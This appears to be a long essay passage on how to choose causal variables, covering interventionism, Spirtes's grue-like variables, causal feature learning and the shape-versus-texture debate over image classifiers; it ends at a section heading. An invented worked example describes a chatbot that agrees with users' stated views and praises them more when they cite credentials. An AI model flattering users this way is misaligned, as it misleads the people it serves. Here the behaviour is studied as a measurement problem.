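- A variable should be a clear target for intervention. Gross national product does badly, as Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, point out, since it is hard to say which of the policies that affect it would count as interventions on it.
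- Its effects on the other variables should be unambiguous. Total cholesterol fails for heart disease.
- It should be possible to set it to any of its values whatever the values of the others. The hours someone spends on work, sleep, exercise and everything else fail, because they add up to 24.
- Its values should be fine enough to show the dependence that exists. "Took some aspirin" hides the difference between one tablet and fifty.
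- Researchers should be able to measure and change it. They can do this with the pressure of a gas but not with the velocity of every molecule.
- Its relations to other variables should be stable. A dose per kilogram of body weight usually predicts a drug's effect on both children and adults better than a dose in milligrams.
- The causal picture should have few arrows. Height and weight are better than height plus weight and height minus weight, because a diet that changes only weight changes both the sum and the difference.

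The requirement of independent values matters because without it we may be unable to separate the effects of different variables. If someone exercises an hour more and works an hour less, and her health improves, we can't attribute the improvement to the exercise rather than the shorter working day. Janzing and Garrido Mejia add that it isn't clear whether she intervened on exercise or on work unless we consider her intentions. A prompt's word count, sentence count and average sentence length are also tied together. For the same reason, total cholesterol, LDL and HDL shouldn't all appear as separate causes in one model.

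The criteria can conflict. Finer variables are usually less ambiguous, but coarser ones are often easier to measure and apply to more cases. Exercise and diet are clearer targets for intervention than obesity, but someone forecasting a country's mortality over several decades may do better with obesity, which is easier to monitor and combines the effects of many habits. Stability can also conflict with having a clear target. Defining a cause to include background conditions makes its relations more stable but leaves it unclear what a single intervention on it would be.

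Dong thinks we can tolerate some ambiguity for the sake of other benefits, or reduce it by narrowing the range of cases. For example, ecosystems with more species tend to be more stable, but two habitats with the same diversity can differ in stability because their species interact differently. Diversity may still be a good variable for comparing habitats whose species interact in similar ways.

There is no formula for weighing the criteria, and researchers can have different aims, such as explanation or mere prediction. But on Woodward's view, once they have settled on an aim, facts about the system determine whether a given set of variables serves it, so causal claims are not a matter of taste.

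### Green, grue and two particles

Two sets of variables can contain the same information and still lead to different causal conclusions. This harder problem resembles a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. "Grue" looks artificial to us, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green".

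Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, gives a causal version. Two particles sit on a line at positions P1 and P2 and stay where they are unless someone moves them. We could instead describe them with

C = 2 × P1 + P2  
D = P1 + 2 × P2

Anyone who knows C and D can work out the positions, since P1 = (2C − D)/3 and P2 = (2D − C)/3. But changing one variable in either description changes both variables in the other. Suppose the particles are at 2 and 3, so that C is 7 and D is 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes C to 3 and D to 6. Lowering C to 4 while keeping D at 8 means moving the first particle to 0 and the second to 4.

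The descriptions can also differ on what causes what. In a simplified version of another of Spirtes's examples, each step sets B to three times A's previous value and returns A to 0. C is 2A + B, and D is A + 2B. All four variables start at 0.

| Intervention | A and B just afterward | One step later | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 1, keep B at 0 | 1 and 0 | B is 3 | A affects B |
| Set B to 1, keep A at 0 | 0 and 1 | A is 0 | B does not affect A |
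| Set C to 3, keep D at 0 | 2 and −1 | D is 12 | C affects D |
| Set D to 3, keep C at 0 | −1 and 2 | C is −3 | D affects C |

An experimenter who uses A and B finds an influence in one direction only, while another who uses C and D finds that each variable affects the other, even though both have done their experiments properly. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends Spirtes's result to linear causal models in general and asks how far interventions or a preference for simpler systems can help us choose between such sets of variables. Weichwald and Peters summarize a two-variable example of his in which the choice may remain open even if we can intervene.

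If someone tells the two experimenters exactly which changes she will make, they predict the same result, in different words. They disagree only about which actions count as changing just one thing, and no further experiment will settle that. So experiments alone don't pick out a single right set of variables, though we may have other reasons to prefer one.

One such reason is that the particles are in different places, so an ordinary push can move one and leave the other alone. To set C to a chosen value without disturbing D, someone has to know both positions and move both particles at once. Spirtes accepts that this may make the positions the right variables here, but doubts that the argument extends to most of science. A country's GDP and its inflation are not in different places, and neither are a person's IQ and her political attitudes. We often don't know which variable a law or a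 therapy changes. A drug could easily change total cholesterol without changing the difference between LDL and HDL, and then the total and the difference would be the natural variables for describing its effect.

Simplicity is another reason to prefer A and B. In the table, they need one arrow, while C and D need two. In the particle example, if the positions are independent and equally variable, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and, Spirtes argues, nothing else causes both. Standard methods for inferring causes assume that such correlations don't occur, so they work less well with C and D. This is a good practical reason to choose the simpler set, but it doesn't prove that nature is simple in the terms we prefer.

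Janzing and Garrido Mejia suggest instead that we first choose which actions to treat as elementary, then define the causal structure so that each action directly changes only one part of it. This makes explicit the choice that Spirtes's examples depend on, but we still have to make it. Replacing one word of a prompt is an obvious candidate for an elementary action on a language model, but it can change the topic, the tone and the user's apparent background at once. The simplest action for the experimenter may therefore change several things that affect the model's output.

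C and D together leave nothing out, so they avoid the ambiguity of total cholesterol. The ambiguity appears when we drop one of them. Spirtes illustrates this with two variables that can each be 0 or 1, which we can think of as two light switches. Let M be whether the switches match. Changing M alone means flipping the second switch if we describe the system by M and the first switch, and flipping the first if we describe it by M and the second. If M is our only variable, "make the switches match" could mean flipping either one. If a lamp depends only on the first switch, which one we flip determines whether the lamp changes.

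### Relative to a set of variables

The philosopher Michael Strevens objected in 2007 that Woodward's definitions make causation depend on which variables we choose. Part of this dependence is harmless. If our variables are a switch and a lamp, the switch is a direct cause of the light, but it becomes an indirect cause if we add the current in the wire. Both descriptions predict that flipping the switch will turn on the lamp. Woodward accepts that "direct cause" is relative to the chosen variables. But he holds that X is a cause of Y, without qualification, as long as it counts as one in some set of variables, known or unknown.

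A bolder reply is that the dependence is useful. To ask what an intervention would do, we have to separate what we might change from the background we take for granted and from whatever makes the change. Choosing variables is a way to do this. A guest who can only press switches has good reason to choose different variables from an electrician who can rewire the house.

This reply works for the switch and the lamp, and also for A and B against C and D, since "A affects B" and "C affects D" are about different variables and can both be true. But it doesn't justify using total cholesterol as a causal variable. A researcher who leaves LDL and HDL out of her variable set can run a trial and get a precise number, but that number will mislead a doctor who uses a different drug.

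Relativity may even protect the definition of an intervention from a problem that Hoffmann-Kolss (2023) raises in *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?* The problem concerns disjunctive variables, whose values have the form "this or that". Suppose we test whether a woman's headaches cause her rashes by giving her a painkiller and seeing whether the rash changes. She is also allergic to apples. The variable Z is 1 if she eats apples or takes no painkiller, and 0 otherwise.

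If she has taken a painkiller and eaten no apples, Z is 0. Feeding her an apple changes Z to 1 and gives her a rash, so Z is a cause of the rash on Woodward's definition. But an intervention on her headaches must not be correlated with any cause of the rash that bypasses the headaches. Giving her a painkiller is correlated with Z because of how we defined Z, so it doesn't count as an intervention. We can define a similar variable for any other way of changing her headaches. Then no intervention on her headaches is possible, and they can't be a cause of anything that has another cause, whatever the facts are.

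Hoffmann-Kolss argues that ignoring correlations that come only from definitions makes things worse. To test whether the headache affects the rash, we have to hold the rash's other causes fixed. Suppose she has a headache, no rash, no painkiller and no apples, so Z is 1. If we give her the painkiller, we can keep Z at 1 only by feeding her an apple. Her headache goes away, she gets a rash, and we conclude that the headache affects the rash, even if the two are unrelated.

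We can't ban all disjunctive variables, because we need some of them, such as "ate apples or apple products". Hoffmann-Kolss proposes asking whether the alternatives share a causal power that is relevant to the effect. Apples, apple juice and apple pie can all give this woman a rash. Eating an apple and going without a painkiller share no such power, so an experimenter can ignore Z. The lack of a shared power also makes the effect of setting Z to 1 ambiguous, because it causes a rash if we give her an apple but not if we withhold a painkiller.

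An interventionist could instead consider only the variables in a chosen set and leave Z out of that set, but would then need a reason that wouldn't also let a careless experimenter leave out apples. Shared causal powers provide such a reason, but using them requires some knowledge of what causes rashes before we can say what counts as an intervention in a study of rashes.

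## A worked calculation of how finely to group causes and effects

Total cholesterol is a poor guide to treatment because it groups patients with very different risks together. One remedy is to start with the most detailed description available and merge two cases only if they have the same effect. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) turned this idea into a rule for images, which consist of thousands of pixels and don't come divided into variables. The rule also works for any other inputs that an experimenter can set, including prompts.

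### Same effect, same group

Let E be the behavior, sorted into outcomes such as "pecks" and "doesn't peck". P(E | do(x)) is then a list of probabilities, one for each outcome, for an experiment in which someone sets the input to x. Two inputs belong in one group exactly when their lists match:

P(E | do(x1)) = P(E | do(x2))

The right cause variable for E is then the group that an input belongs to. Chalupka and colleagues call this approach causal feature learning.

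Because the rule uses do(x), it ignores features that predict a behavior without causing it. In the paper's main example, some images contain a horizontal bar, which makes a certain behavior more likely. A hidden factor also makes the behavior more likely and puts vertical bars in images. Both kinds of bar predict the behavior equally well, but drawing a vertical bar on an image changes neither the hidden factor nor the behavior. The rule therefore sorts the images only by whether they have a horizontal bar.

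Every group has a definite effect because all its members have the same effect. The grouping is also the coarsest with this property. In any other grouping whose effects are all definite, two inputs in the same group must have the same effect, or the group's effect would depend on which one the experimenter used. The rule therefore puts those two inputs together as well. So each group in the other grouping lies inside one of the rule's groups, which makes the other grouping finer.

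This is close to Yablo's criterion. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* argues that when effects are a matter of chance, Yablo's condition that a cause be enough for its effect becomes the condition that it have a definite effect. Suppose Sophie the pigeon pecks at 90% of red tiles, whatever the shade. We can't say she would have pecked if a scarlet tile had been crimson, but we can say she would have been just as likely to. Yablo's other condition, that nothing less specific would have been enough, becomes the preference for the coarsest grouping. If we describe tiles by hue, in degrees from 0 to 360, the rule puts all the red hues in one group and all the others in another.

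The same paper argues for preferring the coarser of two variables with definite effects because it gives more information. If changing a tile from red to non-red has a definite effect on pecking, then changing it from scarlet to cyan has that effect too, but the reverse doesn't follow. The original rule doesn't apply to Franklin-Hall's scarlet/cyan variable, because it only compares ways of dividing up the same set of inputs. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* extends the comparison to variables that cover only some of the inputs. Scarlet falls within red and cyan within non-red, so red/non-red counts as coarser and is preferred.

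Franklin-Hall's other challenge is the pigeon who also pecks when someone tickles her chin. Under the rule, the right variable is "red or tickled" if tickling is among the possibilities under study, and "red" if it isn't. This is consistent, but it moves the problem from the choice of variable to the choice of possibilities. The rule also ignores similarity, so it allows groups that Rubenstein's requirement of cohesion forbids, such as red and green for the pigeon trained to peck at both.

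### Four prompts

Here is an invented example. A user asks a chatbot whether a four-day week would raise output at their company. In three versions of the prompt, the user also says that it would, and does so politely, forcefully, or after mentioning a doctorate in economics. In the fourth version, the user gives no opinion. A reply "agrees" if it says that output would rise, and it contains praise if it compliments the user. Suppose we know the exact probabilities:

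| Prompt | Agrees, with praise | Agrees, without praise | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the view politely | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| States the view forcefully | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| States the view with credentials | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| States no view | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 |

First take agreement as the behavior and ignore praise. The probability of agreement is the sum of the first two columns:

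- polite: 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7
- forceful: 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7
- credentials: 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7
- no view: 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2

The rule gives two groups, and the cause variable is whether the user states a view. Credentials make no difference, so giving them a separate category would be the same mistake as saying Sophie pecked because the tile was scarlet.

If we count all three outcomes, the polite and forceful prompts still have identical rows, but the row for credentials differs from both, so there are three groups. "States a view" is now an ambiguous variable because it leads to praise with probability 0.1 or 0.4, depending on how the user states the view.

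So how finely we should group causes depends on how finely we group effects. We can't say whether credentials matter until we decide whether praise counts as an effect, and researchers who study sycophancy sometimes count it separately from agreement. Merging outcomes can merge groups of prompts but can never split one, because if two prompts have identical lists of outcome probabilities, the lists stay identical when we add up the same entries in each.

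Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, use this method to describe one system at several levels of detail. They simulated 100 neurons that respond to images. A horizontal bar triggers a pulse of activity with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar triggers a rhythm with probability 0.8. If the effect includes both responses, the images fall into four groups: those with a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both, or neither. If the effect is only the pulse, they fall into two groups, those with a horizontal bar and those without. "Contains a vertical bar" is then ambiguous, because the probability of a pulse is 0.8 if the image also has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't.

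They also argue that almost all possible systems have no such simplification, so finding one suggests that separate mechanisms are at work. In the invented table, the three prompts that state a view get exactly the same amount of agreement but different amounts of praise. If a real model behaved like this on many topics, that would be some evidence that separate processes in the model govern agreement and praise.

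### Starting from the cause

So far we have started with a behavior and looked for its cause, but often we start with a cause and look for its effect. For example, a company may have software that can detect whether a prompt states a view, but can't detect credentials, and want to know what effect stating a view has. In *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024) ask how finely to describe the effect of a cause we have already chosen.

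We can't just look for an effect to which the cause is proportional, because there may not be one. Suppose we are interested in scarlet tiles. "Scarlet" isn't proportional to Sophie's pecking, so a strict follower of Yablo might have to say that scarlet tiles have no effect on her. Eberhardt and colleagues think this is clearly wrong, and take it as a reason to side with Woodward and treat proportionality as a virtue of causal claims, not a condition for their truth.

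Their own answer reverses the preference for coarseness. We should choose the most specific description for which the effect is still definite. For example, a scarlet tile makes Sophie touch it and also makes her peck at it. "Pecks" is the better description because it is more specific and just as reliable.

In the example of the four prompts, "states a view" has no definite effect on the full set of three outcomes. There are three ways to merge two of them:

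| Outcomes merged | Probability for the polite and forceful prompts | Probability for the credentials prompt | Definite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of agreement | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Agreement with praise, and disagreement | 0.4 | 0.7 | No |
| Agreement without praise, and disagreement | 0.9 | 0.6 | No |

The company should therefore describe the effect of stating a view as a change in agreement and say nothing definite about praise.

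There is only one winner here, but this isn't guaranteed. Eberhardt and colleagues give an example with four outcomes, to which we can add some labels. Suppose a user can signal that they are in a hurry in two ways, with these results:

| | Short, with warning | Short, no warning | Long, with warning | Long, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One way | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Another way | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

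In both cases, half the replies are short and half contain a warning, so the effects on length and on warnings are each definite. But the effect on the combination of the two is not definite, because warnings appear mostly in long replies in one case and mostly in short replies in the other. "Short or long" and "warning or no warning" are equally specific, so the rule doesn't determine which to use. This problem doesn't arise when we group causes, because the coarsest grouping is always unique.

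The most specific description can also be needlessly specific. In another of their examples, a cause has three values and the effect has four:

| Cause | e1 | e2 | e3 | e4 | e3 or e4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| c3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

All the effects are definite, so under the rule we keep e3 and e4 apart. But e3 is twice as likely as e4 under both c2 and c3, and neither ever happens under c1, so the cause affects whether one of the two happens but not which one. The distinction doesn't help us work backward to the cause either, since e3 is three times as likely under c2 as under c3, and so is e4. Eberhardt and colleagues therefore suggest an optional further step of merging outcomes whose probabilities always rise and fall in the same proportion. (The 2016 paper on multi-level systems merged outcomes only if they were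 equally likely under every value of the cause, which would have kept e3 and e4 apart.) In the four-prompt example, this optional step still keeps agreement with praise separate from agreement without praise, because credentials change the ratio of their probabilities.

The optional step can merge outcomes that should be kept separate. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) gives an example with invented figures on smoking, in which people with any given smoking habit are as likely to die before 50 as to live past 90. The 2016 rule and the later rule about proportions both merge these into one outcome, "dies before 50 or after 90". This accurately summarizes what smoking controls in the imaginary population, but nobody would want a doctor to use it. Similarly, an auditor shouldn't merge refusals with dangerous instructions just because a change in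 the prompt doubled the rate of both.

If we go further and combine e2, e3 and e4, the outcome is certain for every value of the cause, which is convenient if we want a simple law. But c2 and c3 then look identical, although c3 makes e2 seven times as likely as c2 does. Merging everything would also always give certainty. Eberhardt and colleagues leave it to the researcher to decide whether certainty is worth losing distinctions like the one between c2 and c3.

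They also leave open how to search efficiently, which they call a difficult problem. There are 5 ways to group three outcomes but 115,975 ways to group ten, and an experimenter who sorts a chatbot's replies by content, tone and length can easily have more than ten outcomes.

### Rates that are almost equal

In a real experiment we don't know the exact probabilities. If two prompts both have a true agreement rate of 0.70 and we sample 100 replies to each, the two counts of agreeing replies will match exactly only about 6% of the time. If we applied the rule literally to measured rates, it would put almost every prompt in its own group.

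More data doesn't solve this, because the true rates probably differ slightly too. In Kinney and Watson's figures, 2.6% of Marlboro smokers and 2.4% of other smokers die before 50, compared with 0.1% of nonsmokers. The exact rule puts the two kinds of smoker in separate groups. With enough replies, an experimenter could detect a similarly small difference between "I think" and "I believe", so the level of detail in her variables would depend on how many replies she could collect.

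So we need some tolerance. Suppose we say that two prompts have the same effect if their rates differ by no more than 0.05, and we have three prompts with rates of 0.70, 0.74 and 0.78:

- 0.70 and 0.74 differ by 0.04, so they count as the same.
- 0.74 and 0.78 differ by 0.04, so they count as the same.
- 0.70 and 0.78 differ by 0.08, so they count as different.

With a tolerance, "same effect" is no longer transitive, because A can match B and B can match C without A matching C. It therefore doesn't divide the prompts into groups. We could put B with either A or C, and the rule doesn't favor either choice. The proof that there is a single coarsest grouping no longer holds. If we instead merged every matching pair, eleven prompts with rates rising from 0.50 to 0.90 in steps of 0.04 would all end up in one group.

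One fix is to use fixed bins, such as 0.70 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 0.80. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) uses binning to extend the method to continuous variables. Bins restore transitivity, but they separate 0.749 from 0.751 and keep 0.701 with 0.749. Chalupka and colleagues (2016) start with too many groups and then merge those whose probabilities are similar enough. They set a threshold for merging in their experiment, but advise that with so few groups to compare, merging them by hand works best in practice.

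It seems better to admit that the groups are approximate. A researcher can report the largest difference within each group and the smallest difference between groups. If rates differ by at most 0.03 within groups and by at least 0.40 between them, any sensible tolerance produces the same groups. If the rates are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, the model's behavior may have no sharp divisions, and a variable with many values will describe it better than two or three groups.

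The result also depends on which inputs the experimenter tried. Suppose we add a fifth prompt, in which the user states the view but admits to being unsure, and the chatbot agrees with probability 0.45. "States a view" no longer has a definite effect on agreement, although nothing about the chatbot has changed. Chalupka and colleagues recommend using as broad a range of inputs as is reasonable. They could include 2,500 images of each relevant kind in their simulation only because they had designed the neurons and knew which kinds were relevant.

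Each row of the table may hide the same problem, since there are many ways to state a view politely. The rule assumes that we start with inputs whose effects are definite. Chalupka and colleagues call it an open question what happens if the starting units already group cases with different effects. For language models, a suitable unit is the exact text of a prompt together with the sampling settings, because these fix the probability of every possible reply. But there are far too many texts to test them all.

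Observational data can reduce the number of experiments needed. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, with rare exceptions, inputs that predict the same behavior in observational data also have the same effect under intervention. An experimenter can therefore group inputs by the behavior that usually follows them, test one input from each group, and merge the groups that turn out to have the same effect. Kinney and Watson point out that the exceptions are rare only under one particular way of measuring the space of possible systems. The experimenter also needs good estimates of what follows each input, and records of ordinary chats can't provide them for prompts that appear only once.

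### Trading detail for information or usefulness

We could measure how much information we lose by ignoring a distinction, instead of setting a tolerance. One unit for this is the bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, scores a causal description by its effective information, which is how much we can learn from the outcome about which intervention took place, if every possible intervention was equally likely. In one example, a system has eight states. Each of the first seven leads to one of those seven at random, and the eighth always leads back to itself. If we set the system to each of the eight states equally often, the outcome gives us just over half a bit of information about which state we set. If we merge the first seven states into one and set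 each of the two resulting states equally often, we can always identify the state we set from the outcome, which gives us 1 bit. The coarser description therefore scores higher, and Hoel calls this causal emergence.

We can do the same calculation for the four invented prompts and their three outcomes. We follow Hoel in treating an intervention on a group of prompts as an equal mixture of the prompts in it.

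| Grouping of the prompts | Bits, if each group is equally likely | Bits, if each prompt is equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| All four separate | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Polite or forceful; credentials; no view | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| States a view; no view | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Hoel's measure, in the middle column, is highest for the three groups that the exact rule picks out. It can also merge prompts whose rates are almost equal, without a set tolerance. If credentials had raised the probability of agreement with praise only from 0.10 to 0.12, and lowered the probability of agreement without praise to 0.58, two groups would have scored 0.19 and three groups 0.17. The measure would then have merged all three prompts that state a view.

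But the meaning of the score is less clear. Merging the polite and forceful prompts raises it from 0.22 to 0.24 only because we now use those prompts, together, a third of the time instead of half the time. Hoel acknowledges this and attributes the gain to the change in how often we make each intervention. The best description under this measure can also merge states with different effects. In a variant of the eight-state example, it merges the first seven states even though they lead to different mixtures of outcomes. *Causal Emergence* (2022) objects that interventions on such variables are significantly ambiguous. If an experimenter always produces the merged state in the same way, an average over the seven states won't tell her what to expect.

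Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz, in *Comparing Causes* (2017), also measure proportionality by the average information that interventions carry about the effect. If we keep the probability of each prompt fixed, as in the right-hand column, merging prompts can never increase this quantity. Merging the polite and forceful prompts loses no information, but merging credentials with them loses about a third. So the measure doesn't by itself favor coarser variables, but unlike the exact rule, it shows how much information they lose. The loss depends on how often each prompt occurs. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues show in *Measuring causal specificity* that a related measure isn't well defined without those probabilities. A company could take them from its users' actual prompts. If hardly any users mention a doctorate, ignoring credentials loses very little information on average, however much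 they matter to the few who do.

A bit of information can also be worthless to the person who receives it. Kinney (2018), in *Getting the details just right*, imagines an insurance agent who wants to know whether a customer smokes. If she never insures smokers, she has no reason to pay to find out how many cigarettes he has smoked, but she does have a reason if she would insure a light smoker. Kinney concludes that an explanation has the right amount of detail for someone when it includes everything that person would pay to know and nothing else.

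Kinney and Watson build this into causal feature learning. Their version groups two causes together if both are the best available choice for a given person, or if neither is. It separates two outcomes if they differ in value to that person. The two kinds of smoker go together, because not smoking is better than either, and dying young stays separate from dying old. But this method always divides causes into the best and the rest, so it groups a slightly worse option with a disastrous one. This grouping works for someone who will certainly take the best option, but not for someone who may have to settle for another.

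A critic might object that such a method only repeats what people already care about and discovers nothing about the system. Kinney and Watson reply that discovery always serves some goal. Woodward, in a comment on *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, finds it plausible that people trade proportionality against other things, but doubts that there is one correct trade-off. He isn't sure how a general theory should work if people's goals vary widely.

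For AI models, it seems best to keep the two questions separate. A company that cares only about whether its chatbot agrees too readily can safely ignore credentials, but one that also worries about flattery can't. The two companies would group the four prompts differently, and each grouping could suit the company's needs. But the chatbot's probabilities are the same for both companies, and they show that it responds to credentials.

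## Shape or texture: what image classifiers respond to

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested image classifiers on images that had the shape of one object and the texture of another, and concluded that the networks rely mainly on texture. Many researchers had assumed for years that classifiers recognize objects by their shape. Later work suggests that whether they rely on shape or texture depends heavily on what counts as shape and on what it means to rely on a feature.

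### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues studied convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small filters. The networks had trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs. They did badly on silhouettes and outline drawings, possibly because their training included no images in those styles rather than because the texture was missing. The researchers therefore used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 images that looked more natural, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks sorted these into 16 categories.

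The score counted only answers that matched one of the two cues:

preference for shape = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People followed shape in 96% of cases. ResNet-50, a widely used network, followed shape in 22% of cases and texture in the other 78%. Three other networks followed texture in 57% to 83% of cases.

When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on copies of ImageNet repainted in the style of random paintings, its preference for shape rose to 81%, so the network's design didn't force it to rely on texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* likewise reported that convolutional networks trained on images with conflicting shape and texture learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture, but that those trained on ImageNet mostly classify by texture.

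### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that this experiment forces a choice between shape and texture and leaves out color. When the two conflict, the classifier may just be responding to the more conspicuous one.

They also object that the texture cues contained more than texture, including color and local shape. The "bottle texture", for example, was a photograph of many bottles side by side. Geirhos and colleagues knowingly used a definition of texture that allows this, but a network that answers "bottle" may still be responding to small bottle shapes.

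Style transfer also spread the texture over the background, so the networks had more texture than shape to use. Geirhos and colleagues ran a control in which the texture filled only the object's silhouette. They found that the networks' preference for texture was weaker, but they also found those images harder to interpret.

The last objection is that people may have favored shape because they answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape and click on the texture, and they still tended to choose the shape. That makes it less likely that the icons explain the whole preference. But when Kim, Lee and colleagues asked people to name both cues in these images (*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, 2026), they got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. Some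 of Geirhos and colleagues' participants may therefore have chosen the shape because they couldn't recognize the texture.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They used 800 photographs in 16 categories and tested 20 participants. Participants saw each photograph in only one version, for a fifth of a second, and answered by clicking on a word or on "not clear". The researchers reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed color by making the photographs gray. They disrupted global shape, an object's overall outline, by cutting the image into 9 squares and shuffling them. They disrupted local shape, the shape of the object's parts, by doing the same with 36 squares.

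This table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs, for people and for five of the 12 networks:

| | Less texture | No color | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 100% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 80% | 92% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 87% | 95% | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93% | 97% | 95% | 65% |
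| EfficientNet | 89% | 99% | 87% | 24% |
| CLIP ViT | 95% | 98% | 96% | 76% |

The finer shuffle hurt the older ResNet50 far more than the loss of texture did. Modern training greatly reduced the damage without changing the architecture, but EfficientNet, which also had an elaborate training recipe, did no better than the older ResNet50. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to people.

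Some of the gap between people and networks depends on the scoring. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above one half. When they instead took the most likely category as the network's answer, ConvNeXtV2 scored 75% on the finer shuffle, about the same as people, and the older ResNet50 scored 36%.

The choice of output categories may matter too. With all 1,000 ImageNet categories, which include many breeds of dog, the average category kept only 62% of its accuracy without texture, and 24% after the finer shuffle. Texture plausibly matters more for telling a terrier from a spaniel than for telling a dog from a truck. But the photographs also differed, since the 16-category test mostly used ones that a ResNet50 had classified with high confidence.

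Burgert and colleagues then trained the same architecture on medical and satellite images. Most of the medical classifiers depended heavily on color, which carries diagnostic information in stained tissue and skin lesions, though the chest X-rays were already gray. The satellite classifiers depended more on texture and color, and less on local shape, than classifiers of everyday photographs did, perhaps because fields and housing look like repeating patterns from above. The question of what convolutional networks respond to is therefore too general, even for a single architecture.

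### Two kinds of shape

Whether the older ResNet50 seems to rely more on shape or on texture depends on how shape is removed. The network loses 20% of its accuracy without texture, compared with 17% when shape is removed by shuffling 9 squares and 72% when it is removed by shuffling 36. "Shape removed" is therefore an ambiguous variable, like total cholesterol, and a study that used only one of the two shuffles could have reached either conclusion.

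Splitting shape into global and local helps, but the labels are slightly inaccurate. Shuffling 36 squares also destroys the outline, so it removes more than local shape. In a separate check, the older ResNet50 scored 92% with 4 shuffled squares, 55% with 16 and 7% with 64. This decline has no obvious point where global shape ends and local shape begins. The size of the squares may be a better variable than either label.

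Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, isolated global arrangement more directly. They generated pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square pieces form, say, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A model gets credit only if it names both animals, so it can't succeed by recognizing the pieces alone. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet scored 24% and 78%.

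Training on repainted images greatly raises the preference for shape, but it had little or no effect on this score. So the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained, whose preference for shape rose from 22% to 81%, may have learned to disregard texture, or to use local contours, without getting much better at detecting how the parts of an object fit together.

### Preference and reliance

The two experiments also measure different effects. The first measures *preference*, meaning which cue wins when they disagree. The second measures *reliance*, meaning how much accuracy the network loses when a cue is missing:

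reliance on texture = 1 − (accuracy without texture / accuracy on originals)

A network that recognizes shapes perfectly could still classify images by texture whenever it recognizes one, and use shape only when it doesn't. It would call every cat with an elephant's skin an elephant, so its preference for texture would be 100%. But it would still answer "cat" if we smoothed the fur in an ordinary photograph of a cat, so its reliance on texture would be zero.

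Both experiments intervene on texture, but the first replaces cat fur with elephant skin and the second replaces it with smooth fur. The same problem arose with the pigeon, where the effect of a scarlet tile depended on whether the alternative was crimson or cyan. Which effect to measure depends on the use. Someone worried that a car with a printed wrap will fool a classifier should measure preference, while someone worried about a blurry camera should measure reliance.

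The 80% figure doesn't refute Geirhos and colleagues, because a network can keep most of its accuracy without texture and still follow texture when it conflicts with shape. Burgert and colleagues' objection that the "texture" cues contained local shapes is a better argument against the original finding.

A preference score also doesn't show how well a network recognizes either cue. Kim and colleagues point out that a model that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time has the same score as one that gets them right 80% and 20% of the time. They tested a range of convolutional networks on the original conflict images, with all 1,000 categories available as answers. On average, the top answer matched the shape for 4% of images and the texture for 21%, so it matched neither for three quarters of them. When they stored the networks' numbers less and less precisely, the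 preference for shape rose, even though tests of each cue by itself showed that the networks were getting worse at recognizing both.

Kim and colleagues built those tests from cleaner images that contain only one cue, either white outlines on black or scrambled patches from inside an object. Half of their 20 categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and half have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. ResNet-50's texture score fell from 0.77 on the old images to 0.49 on the new ones. Kim and colleagues still describe the score as a preference, but no cues compete in the new images. The score seems to measure a third effect, how well a network can use each cue alone. The imaginary network that follows texture in every conflict could also score about 0.5.

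Researchers don't always distinguish these effects. Girija (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, assumes that convolutional networks have a strong texture bias and reports reducing this bias in a ResNet-50 from 55% to 30%, measured on conflict images. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses both kinds of test and more carefully describes its result as a shift in preference toward shape rather than a strict reduction in reliance on texture.

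### Did the changes remove the right thing?

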